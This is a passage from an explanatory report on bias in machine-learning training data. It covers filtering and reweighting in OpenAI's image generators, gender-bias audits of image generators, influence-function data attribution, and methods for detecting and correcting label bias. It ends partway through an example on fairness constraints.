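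But that setting produced only seven false alerts, which the laboratory acknowledges is too few to reveal a difference between groups. Its figures imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on about half of her walks. False alerts would be rarer on the street, because police watchlists are much shorter than the test's list of 180,000 faces. With 18,000 faces and a threshold of 55, the laboratory expects about one false alert per 5,700 passers-by. At a threshold of 50, however, it expects about one per 375 Black women, well above the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests. The system's fairness therefore depends on officers keeping the threshold high, and the test included only 60 Black women to check how high it needs to be.

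## An image generator made more biased by cleaning its data

DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, draws pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after filtering out violent and sexual images so that the model would not learn to produce them. In a post about these safeguards, OpenAI reported that the filters had apparently removed more pictures of women than of men, and that a test model trained on the filtered images drew chief executives almost only as men.

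The face-analysis programs probably failed because developers had collected too few photographs of darker-skinned women. OpenAI, by contrast, had collected images of women, but a safety measure removed some of them.

### What the filters removed

OpenAI trained its own classifiers to use as filters. Staff defined each category, gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and had people label more images that were hard to classify. They set the classifiers to remove anything doubtful, because it is easier to train a model on more data later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

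To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on all the images and the other on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on all the images generated more pictures of men than of women, and the one trained on the filtered set generated almost only men.

The filters used only the images, so the captions provided a separate measure of what they removed. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" became 6% less frequent. If the two words had started equally common, women's share would have fallen from 50% to about 48%, a smaller shift than the pictures of chief executives suggest. The filters may have affected some kinds of picture much more than the average, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI gave no counts for the chief executives, and there was only one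 model of each kind, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

OpenAI suspected two causes. Pictures of women on the internet may be sexualised more often than pictures of men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. Or the classifiers themselves may have been biased, with a higher false positive rate for pictures of women. Counting the harmless pictures of each sex in a sample of the removed images could separate the two causes, but the post reports no such check.

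Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *Large image datasets* (2020) used a classifier to score ImageNet's categories for sexual content and found that young women dominated the highest-scoring ones. That result could reflect either the images themselves or bias in the classifier. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) examined the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. The researchers could not tell whether captions from pictures of women led to more sexual images or the checker was more likely to flag women.

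Filters unrelated to safety can also remove data about some groups more than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a common quality filter, which keeps an image if a model rates the image as matching its caption. The filter was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and more likely to keep data about Western countries.

### Weighting the images that were left

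The standard reweighting formula needs to know which group each example belongs to. OpenAI's images had no such labels, and the filters could have skewed many things besides the balance of men and women. The company therefore used a method that finds the skew without anyone naming the groups:

1. Draw equal numbers of images at random from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. Train a classifier to estimate which dataset an image came from.
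3. Give each image in the filtered dataset the weight P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).
4. Train the generator with each image's error multiplied by its weight.

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one that remains counts four times.

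OpenAI's own illustration uses cats and dogs. Half of a dataset shows cats and half shows dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats. Counting every dog twice restores the balance, and the classifier's formula gives the same result:

| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | Probability of "unfiltered" | Weight | Weighted share |
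|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Dogs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1/2 |

The classifier has to be fairly weak, because a very powerful one could learn exactly which images the filters let through. Those images are in both datasets, so it would give them all the same probability and hence the same weight, which would not correct the bias. A weaker classifier picks up only broader patterns, such as dogs being rarer after filtering. OpenAI used a simple linear model on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content.

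The method partly works against the filter, because it gives the largest weights to the remaining images, such as beach photographs, that most resemble the removed ones. The post does not discuss this drawback. The method also can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely.

### What the repair restored

OpenAI fine-tuned the GLIDE model trained on filtered images, using the new weights. On the prompts that had shown the problem, its pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model, though the post gives no figures.

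The company also recounted the captions, multiplying each one by its image's weight. Of the words "man" and "woman", one was now 1% less frequent than in the original data and the other was 1% more frequent. (The post mixes up its earlier figures for the two words, so it is unclear which rose.) Most of the other keywords that OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies.

This is good evidence that the weights undid much of the filters' effect, because the classifier that set the weights used only images and the test used only text. But word counts describe the training data, not the images a model generates, and they miss any caption that does not mention gender, such as "CEO speaks at a conference".

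OpenAI's formula was also limited in its aim, which was to make the filtered data resemble the data before filtering. Kamiran and Calders' formula instead gives every group the same positive rate. The unfiltered model already drew more male than female chief executives, so a perfect correction would reproduce that bias. OpenAI acknowledged this and treated biases in the original data as outside the scope of the work.

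### Looser filters and rewritten prompts

For its next model, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more images to train on and, OpenAI reports, reduced the model's bias against generating women. Changing the filters is a more direct repair than weighting because it keeps the harmless pictures in the data, but the card does not report how much the bias fell.

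OpenAI also changed the pictures without retraining the model. In July 2022 it began applying a technique to DALL·E 2 whenever a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI reported at the time that users in its tests were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Without the starting rate, it is hard to tell how large the change was, since a rise from 1% to 12% and one from 8% to 96% would both fit.

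With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrites vague prompts before the image model receives them, and OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to specify more varied people. Early versions sometimes overdid this by adding people to scenes without any or giving human features to nonhuman things. On the system card's test of whether ChatGPT rewrote prompts as intended, tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, partly because a second step would have slowed the system.

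Rewriting prompts is quick and easy to reverse, but it leaves the model's bias in place, and the bias reappears whenever a prompt isn't rewritten. The form the bias takes depends on what people ask for. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in users' images tended to be white, young and female. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that when OpenAI later tested the model on prompts such as "a doctor", 86% of the pictures of one person showed a man. ChatGPT probably rewrote the prompts in that test.

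### Whether generators exaggerate their data

If a generator only copies the imbalance in its training set, correcting the data should correct the pictures. If it exaggerates the imbalance, which researchers call bias amplification, the data would need a larger correction or the model would need a separate one. OpenAI has not released DALL·E 2's training set, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a public collection called LAION. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares LAION's pictures of 62 occupations with the ones Stable Diffusion generates.

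For each occupation they calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For example, 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones. The amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

But prompts in such tests leave gender out, while about 60% of the training captions mentioned it. Captions mentioned it more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job: 68% of pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among pictures of engineers whose captions left gender out, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the model's own pictures of engineers.

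Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 |
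| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions used as prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

The 0.68 makes the model look better than it is, because a model asked for a "female mechanic" only has to follow instructions. The 2.05 comes from a fairer test and is still small. With ordinary short prompts, an average gap of 4.35 points remained, and it was statistically significant for two of the four prompt wordings. Some of that gap may come from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts and which OpenAI trained on data it never published.

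Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing training captions with differently worded prompts. A user who types "engineer" may still get nine men out of ten, but the difference in wording affects how the bias can be repaired. Adding pictures labelled "female engineer" may do little to change the results for the plain prompt "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

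In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in the dataset. It labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. They then checked whether the share of women in pictures captioned with a word such as "sailor" predicted the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images for that word. A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between words. The rest could come from indirect associations in the data or from the model itself.

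This is strong evidence that the data shape the bias, but it does not rule out amplification. If a model exaggerated every imbalance by the same factor, its results would fit a straight line just as well.

### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

Newer generators still have strong defaults. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, GPT-4o's image generator drew men in 79% of pictures of one person, down from DALL·E 3's 86%. The share of people classed as white fell further, from 90% to 67%. Even so, more than half the prompts produced the same gender in all 20 attempts. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found that Midjourney, a commercial generator, drew a man for 73.9% of prompts about occupations. The figure was 82.1% when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the work.

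Later versions of a model are not always fairer. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. From the oldest version to the newest, the share of men in the images was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%. On average, women make up about half of the American workforce in those occupations. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew women in 22% of its pictures of social workers, although 82% of American social workers are women.

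The direction of the bias can also change with the company that makes the generator and the wording of the prompt. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave four near-synonyms to two commercial generators, 400 times each. The table shows the share of pictures that software classified as showing men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
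| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Both generators drew people classed as white about 96% of the time. An auditor who prompted only with "someone" would conclude that OpenAI's model favoured women. Similarly, *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found that six open models all drew nurses only as women and surgeons mostly as men, but one, FLUX.1-dev, drew women in most other roles.

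*Strike a POSE* (2026) tests a repair that avoids retraining. It adjusts a picture while the model is generating it, so that men and women in the same job look equally engaged in their work. The repair closed the gap in engagement, partly by showing fewer men at work, but left most of the differences in how the two sexes were presented. It also changed the apparent skin tone in about half the pairs of pictures, and it does not affect whom the model draws when a prompt doesn't specify gender.

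OpenAI now publishes less about this problem than it did in 2025. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers how often the system blocks forbidden pictures but gives no results by gender or race. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also gives no such results, but it confirms that safety classifiers still filter the training data. Outside auditors see only the finished pictures, so they cannot tell whether those filters still remove more images of women than of men.

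## Tracing a model's bias to its training examples

With access to the training data, researchers can try to find which examples caused a model's bias. In principle, they could retrain the model without each example in turn and measure the bias again. With a million examples that would take a million training runs, so researchers instead estimate the effect of removing each example, which they call data attribution.

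### Gender bias in word embeddings

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) traced gender bias in word embeddings to individual newspaper articles. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. The paper studied GloVe, a program that builds these lists from counts of how often words appear near each other, so words with similar contexts get similar lists.

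The researchers trained GloVe on 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. They measured bias with an existing test, WEAT, which uses four sets of eight words: science words such as "physics", arts words such as "poetry", male words and female words. The score takes two steps:

1. For each science or arts word, take its average similarity to the male words and subtract its average similarity to the female words.
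2. Subtract the average result for the arts words from the average for the science words, and divide by the standard deviation of all 16 results.

A score of zero means that science and arts words are equally close to the male words, relative to the female ones. The Times embeddings scored 1.14 on average, so science words were closer to the male words than arts words were, on this relative measure, by more than a standard deviation.

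Brunet's team then estimated how much each article contributed to the score. Most contributed almost nothing. The articles that raised it most included obituaries of male astronomers and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list made up almost entirely of men. An article about the pay gap in astronomy, "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", was among those that lowered it most.

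To check the estimates, the researchers removed sets of articles and trained five new embeddings on what was left. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the total, reversed the score. Across sets of different sizes, the estimates accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the retrained scores. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second word test and with a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles. In all, 38 of the 40 targeted removals changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of the 36 random removals, about as many as would be expected by chance.

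The estimate could not be checked for any single article because the score typically varied by about 11% between training runs on identical text, and the largest contribution, from an obituary, was only about 0.4% of the score.

The removals may not have reduced gender bias in general. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets, and the embeddings of rare words shift most when a few articles are removed. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that someone could manipulate the score this way. They also found that removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the collection, cut the score from 1.35 to 0.11 in word2vec, a different embedding program. A second measure of gender bias moved in the same direction. But both checks used the same science, arts and gender words, so they don't show whether other stereotypes, such as those about nurses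 and engineers, also weakened.

The list of new academy members was also presumably accurate. Deleting it corrects no error and makes science look less dominated by men in the collection than it was when the newspaper reported on it.

### How influence functions work

Brunet and colleagues used an influence function, a technique from statistics that estimates the result of retraining without doing it. If a model has *n* training examples, removing example *z* changes a bias measure *B* by about

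(1/n) · ∇Bᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(z)

The terms are:

- ∇loss(z), the gradient of the loss on *z*: how fast the model's error on this example would rise or fall if each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers, increased slightly. It measures how hard the example pulls on each parameter. In a fully trained model the pulls of all the examples cancel out, so removing one leaves the others slightly unbalanced.
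- H, the Hessian: the curvature of the average error. High curvature means that the data hold a parameter firmly in place. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts the missing pull into a movement of the parameters.
- ∇B: how fast the bias measure changes as each parameter moves. The superscript T means that each of its entries multiplies the movement of the matching parameter, and the products are added up.
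- 1/n: one example's share of the training data.

Suppose a company's model has a single parameter θ, the performance rating it predicts for every woman. The training data are five past ratings of women: 2, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The loss on each rating is ½(θ − rating)², and the total loss is smallest when θ is the average, 6. The model predicts 7 for men, so we measure its bias as B = 7 − θ, which is 1.

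A prejudiced manager gave the rating of 2. The gradient of its loss is θ − 2 = 4. The curvature of this loss is 1, so H⁻¹ is also 1. B falls by one point for every point that θ rises, so ∇B is −1. The formula gives

(1/5) × (−1) × 1 × 4 = −0.8

and predicts that the gap will shrink from 1 to 0.2. The average of the other four ratings is actually 7, so retraining would close the gap completely. The estimate falls short because it treats the removal as a tiny change, and one example in five isn't tiny. With 1,000 examples and the same kind of model, the estimate would be 99.9% of the true change.

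The main practical difficulty is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. The Times embeddings had about 86 million parameters, so the full table would be far too large to store. For the estimate, Brunet and colleagues treated every parameter except the word vectors as fixed, which split H into one block of 200 by 200 numbers for each word. They then needed only the blocks for the words in the test.

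### Cheaper and more accurate estimates

The formula assumes that the error is shaped like a smooth bowl and that training has reached the bottom. But in deep networks, the many-layered models behind most image recognition and language software, the error has many low points, and retraining without an example may lead to a different one.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the training process instead of analysing its end point. Each training step on example *z* moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss. If the gradient for a test example points the same way, the step also reduces the error on the test example. TracIn adds up these effects over saved copies of the model:

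influence = Σ (step size) × ∇loss(z) · ∇loss(test example)

A positive total means *z* helped the model with the test example, and a negative total means it did harm. The method is simple and needs only one training run, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that using only a few saved copies can make the estimates less accurate. The theory also assumes that the model trains on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because it would be far too slow. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that TracIn overestimates the influence of some unusual examples because their gradients are very large.

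Datamodels, which rely on actual retraining, are more accurate but take far more computation. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record how each one does on a test example. They then fit a score for each training example, so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicts how a model trained on that subset will do on the test example. This can require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

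*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates a deep network by logistic regression, a much simpler model for which influence formulas work well. It compresses each example's gradient, which has one number per parameter, into a shorter list by random projection, and averages the results over several trained models. To test the methods, the researchers trained models on random subsets of the data and compared the real results with the predicted ones. TRAK could match datamodels while being 100 to 1,000 times faster to compute, and influence functions did much worse.

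TRAK replaces the network with a simpler model, and *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that this introduces substantial error. The scores can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones, but compressing the gradients too much can prevent this. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many deep networks.

### Deleting the most harmful examples

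Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used TRAK to repair models. Their method needs a small validation set, separate from the training data, in which the developers know each example's group. It has four steps:

1. Train a model and measure its loss on each group in the validation set.
2. Use TRAK to estimate how much each training example helps or harms each group.
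3. Average these effects, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss.
4. Delete every training example whose average is negative, and retrain.

Each group's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its loss. If the losses are 0.2 for the majority and 1.0 for the minority, the weights are 31% and 69%. A training image that helps the majority by 3 units and harms the minority by 2 scores 0.31 × 3 − 0.69 × 2 = −0.45, so the method deletes it.

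The table shows worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets with known shortcuts. In one CelebA task, a model judges from a photograph whether a celebrity is young, and in the other, whether the celebrity has blond hair. It can use gender as a shortcut in both. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and can use words such as "not" as a shortcut. Random deletion here means removing examples at random until every group is the same size.

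| | Standard training | Random deletion | Reweighting | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 76.0% |

D3M did at least as well as reweighting on all four, even though it needs group labels only for the validation set, while reweighting and random deletion need them for every training example. It also kept more of the data. The age dataset had about 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority images, so equalising the groups meant deleting 30,000. D3M got a better result by deleting roughly 10,000. Its drawback is computing time, since the researchers calculated TRAK scores from 100 models, as is usual.

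The deleted images also suggested what caused the bias. Images labelled "young" in which the person had grey hair were among the most harmful, and many of the worst images had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. Deleting all images in the five most harmful categories raised worst-group accuracy on the age task to only 68.4%, less than deleting individually chosen images did.

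A training example can be harmful even if its label is correct. In the waterbird data, a correctly labelled image of a waterbird over water can strengthen the model's link between bird and background. Deleting it reduces the model's reliance on the background, but developers should not assume that every deleted example was mislabelled.

A second version of the method, Auto-D3M, needs no group labels. It groups validation examples whose predictions depend on a different part of the training data from the rest. Worst-group accuracy was 76.0% on the age task, 83.8% on hair, 81.0% on waterbirds and 75.0% on MultiNLI. Using it on ImageNet, the researchers found that a model's results for the tench, a fish, depended on whether a person appeared in the picture. They chose the grouping for MultiNLI by inspection, so the method wasn't fully automatic. No method of this kind can find every disadvantaged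 group, because any set of errors could count as a group.

### Using influence to find wrong labels

Influence scores can also help find label bias. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested this on handwritten digits. They took about 12,000 images of fours and nines and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. They then trained a small network and calculated how much each training image had contributed to the network's mistakes on test images. With a suitable threshold, these scores flagged almost 90% of the altered labels and only 0.4% of the others.

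Chest X-rays proved much harder. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, to negative, and used a network with 11 million parameters. Images with altered labels still tended to get higher scores, but many correctly labelled images also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray they examined closely, three of the ten most harmful training images had altered labels, compared with the one or two expected by chance. They calculated H for only the network's last layer, which may partly explain the failure.

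The experiment also relied on test images with unaltered labels. If the test labels had the same bias as the training labels, the errors the model had copied would be counted as correct and would not be traced.

### Labels that contradict confident predictions

Developers can also find wrong labels without influence scores by training a model on part of the data, applying it to the rest and flagging labels that contradict its confident predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to segmentation, in which a model marks every pixel that belongs to an object, such as a tumour.

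They divided the images into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four, so they never checked a label with a model trained on it. For each class, object or background, they set a threshold equal to the average probability the model gave that class on pixels labelled as that class. They flagged a pixel if the model predicted a different class from the label with a probability above the predicted class's threshold. The share of flagged pixels in each group shows where suspected errors are concentrated. Flagged pixels labelled as object suggest that annotators drew the outlines too large, and those labelled as background suggest that they drew them too small.

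In one experiment, the researchers shrank the outlines on some photographs of women's faces but not men's. With no changes, the suspected error rate for women was 3.1%. It rose to 9.3% when they altered a quarter of the women's outlines and to 15.0% when they altered half, while the men's rate stayed around 3%. The check also correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small.

Altering all the women's outlines weakened the signal, because the model had learned that outlines for women are smaller. The method needs some correct labels to contrast with the wrong ones, so it works best when bias affects only part of a group's data and could miss a bias that every annotator shares.

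The results on real skin photographs were ambiguous for another reason. The suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers added any errors. The difference could mean that the labels were worse for darker skin, or that lesions are harder to outline on darker skin.

To repair the bias, the researchers trained a model to learn each group's outlining style separately, then had it outline everyone in the style of the group with cleaner labels. They measured accuracy as the overlap between predicted and correct outlines. With half of the women's outlines altered, the gap between men and women fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.5, while standard fairness methods left it slightly wider, at 5.6 to 5.8. With all of the women's outlines altered, the new repair reduced the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. But the repair requires knowing which group has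 the better labels. Automatically selecting the group with the lower training loss gave gaps of 4.2 points with half of the outlines altered and 16.1 with all of them altered.

### Testing one suspected cause at a time

Controlled experiments can help separate the effects of bad labels from those of difficult images. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) studied models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans less accurately for younger women. The dataset had two outlines for each of 1,506 patients, one from expert radiologists and one from software. The software's outlines were also worse for younger patients.

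The researchers trained a series of models, each on 349 patients from each of three age groups, and changed one thing at a time. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert outline to 1 for a perfect match. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores among the age groups.

| Training data | Gap |
|---|---|
| Expert outlines | 0.040 |
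| Software outlines for some younger patients | 0.042 |
| Software outlines for some older patients | 0.057 |
| Expert outlines, with the same mix of easy and hard cases at every age | 0.036 |
| Software outlines for everyone | 0.066 |

Younger patients had more difficult cases, but balancing the difficulty reduced the gap by only a tenth, which could be due to chance. Changing the labels from software outlines to expert ones had a larger effect, reducing the gap from 0.066 to 0.040, or by about 40%.

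Parikh, Das and Feragen conclude that tumours in younger women are inherently harder for a model to learn. They point out that these tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more. This explanation is plausible, but they support it mainly by ruling out alternatives and did not test it directly.

The researchers also argue that the partial swaps had no meaningful effect. That fits the result for younger patients but not the one for older patients, where the gap grew by 43%. Neither swap was a strong test of label bias, because they replaced only the outlines for which the software had already done well, so the new labels were close to the old ones.

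The study also shows that biased test labels can make a model's gap look larger or smaller in an audit than it really is. When the researchers tested the first model against the software's outlines instead of the experts', its gap appeared to be 0.056, 40% too large. In the experiment on faces, as the share of altered outlines rose from half to three-quarters, the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points, but the gap measured against altered labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0.

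### Screening a dataset before training

Developers can also look for possible shortcuts before training. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that had learned to associate doctors' pen marks with malignant lesions. The model produced 40% more false positives on images with the marks.

The tool in that article is G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how it works. It extends an approach that *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced for medical images to text and tables as well. For each recorded attribute, such as age or clinic, the tool calculates two numbers:

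- Utility: how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label.
- Detectability: how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or text itself.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it has high utility, meaning that it helps predict the label, and is also easy to detect in the pictures. For example, a clinic that treats mostly cancer patients has high utility, but a model can't exploit this unless something in the pictures reveals the clinic.

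The researchers applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size has nothing to do with cancer, but it may reveal which camera or clinic produced the picture. The original size was still detectable after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. To estimate how much such a shortcut could hurt performance, they added an artificial mark to the training images that was about as useful for predicting cancer as image size, then reversed its link to cancer in the test images. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a malignant image above a benign one, fell by about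 0.2. This is a worst case, since the pattern would rarely reverse completely in real clinics.

An audit that considered only patients' age, sex and skin colour would have missed the largest risks. The zero for skin colour means only that knowing a patient's skin colour told the researchers almost nothing about the label. A dataset with very few dark-skinned patients could get the same result, and a model trained on it could still fail on those patients, as the face-analysis programs did.

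The tool also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate clue. Age, for example, may help to predict cancer because older people get it more often. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave experts to decide which flagged attributes are problems. Because the tool treats the labels as correct, it would not detect a doctor's tendency to miss cancer in one group.

### Matching a language model's answers to its training text

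Data attribution is harder for large language models, which have billions of parameters and train on trillions of words. Park and colleagues applied TRAK to a language model with only 300 million parameters. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* estimates the influence of whole datasets rather than individual examples.

Text search is an alternative that takes less computation. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds passages in a model's training text that match parts of its answer word for word. Such a search works only where developers have the training text, which most companies keep private. A match can show that the model had the chance to learn a claim from a particular page, which helps trace where a false statement might have come from.

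A match between a model's answer and a page in its training data does not prove that the page caused the answer. The same sentence may appear on hundreds of other pages, in which case deleting one would change nothing. A common phrase may also match by accident, because the model could have produced it from general patterns in the language.

Text can also have a strong influence without containing any of the words used in the test. Some of the Times articles that most affected the link between gender and science contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones. Language models can even pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that in other kinds of model, methods based on the similarity between examples often gave convincing-looking results but could not predict what would happen after retraining.

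Bias is especially hard to trace by matching a model's output to its training text, because it usually appears as a pattern across many answers. If a model recommends men for engineering jobs slightly more often than equally qualified women, the source of any single sentence is unlikely to explain the bias. Showing that a set of documents caused the pattern would require retraining the model without them, as Brunet and colleagues did with their embeddings. Even one such run is usually too expensive for the largest language models.

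## Experiments that plant a known bias and then try to remove it

In most real datasets nobody knows which labels are wrong, so developers have to judge a repair against labels that may have the same bias. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the bias themselves. They take data they are willing to treat as correct, damage the training set in a known way and leave the test set alone. They can then measure how much harm the bias did and how much of it a repair undid. However, real bias may not resemble the kind they planted.

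### Weights that recover the true labels

The standard reweighting formula gives two groups the same positive rate, but that rate can be wrong for both. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derived weights that can restore the true rate. They assume that whoever labelled the data was trying to be accurate but was biased against a group. Of all the possible labels with that amount of bias, the recorded ones are then the closest to the truth. Formally, the recorded labels solve

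minimise E[D(y_recorded ‖ y_true)], subject to bias(y_recorded) = ε

y_true is the true probability that a person with given features deserves a positive label, and y_recorded is the probability of a positive label in the records. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. ε is the size of the bias, which could be, for example, the gap between the group's positive rate and the overall rate.

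With bias defined that way, the solution multiplies the true odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. A developer can therefore undo the bias by multiplying the odds by the inverse of that factor, k. To do this, the developer gives positive examples in the disadvantaged group a weight of k/(1 + k), negative examples in that group a weight of 1/(1 + k), and all other examples a weight of ½.

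In the earlier example, groups A and B have 500 people each, and half of each group is truly positive. The records contain 250 positives in A but only 150 in B. B's recorded odds are 150 to 350 and its true odds are 1 to 1, so k is 350/150, or 7/3. The weights in B are then 0.7 for positives and 0.3 for negatives, which makes the weighted counts 105 each and restores B's true rate of 50%. Kamiran and Calders' formula moved both groups to 40%.

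The method gets the right answer here because it keeps A's labels unchanged and uses A's rate as the target. If a smaller share of B were really qualified, the same weights would introduce a bias. Developers don't know k in advance, so the algorithm searches for it by training a model, raising k if the model selects too few people from the disadvantaged group, and training again.

Jiang and Nachum used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test whether a planted bias could be removed. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

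| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Altered labels, no repair | 88.18% |
| Altered labels, model's outputs adjusted after training | 89.79% |
| Altered labels, penalty for unfairness during training | 94.05% |
| Altered labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 97.00% |

The weights recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy without changing any labels. But the researchers had set the algorithm's target using the fact that 10% of the digits should be 2s, and a developer with biased hiring records wouldn't have an equivalent figure. The wrong labels were also spread at random over all the other digits, which is about the easiest pattern to undo.

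On five real datasets, the method usually produced smaller gaps between groups than the alternatives, sometimes with a large loss of measured accuracy. In a dataset on crime in American communities, it cut the violation of equal selection rates from 0.42 to 0.01, while the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Errors were counted against the recorded labels, so nobody can tell how many of the extra errors were corrections of biased labels.

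### When a fairness constraint finds the best model

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and make the model obey a fairness rule during training. One such rule, equal opportunity, requires the model to accept the same share of the positives in each group. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this rule can recover the best possible model from badly biased data, even if the developer doesn't know how large the bias is.

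Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200. In each group, half the people look qualified based on their features, which correctly indicate whether someone is qualified 90% of the time. A biased process then turns 60% of B's positive labels into negatives.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| A, looks qualified | 360 | 40 |
| A, looks unqualified | 40 | 360 |
| B, looks qualified | 36 | 64 |
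| B, looks unqualified | 4 | 96 |

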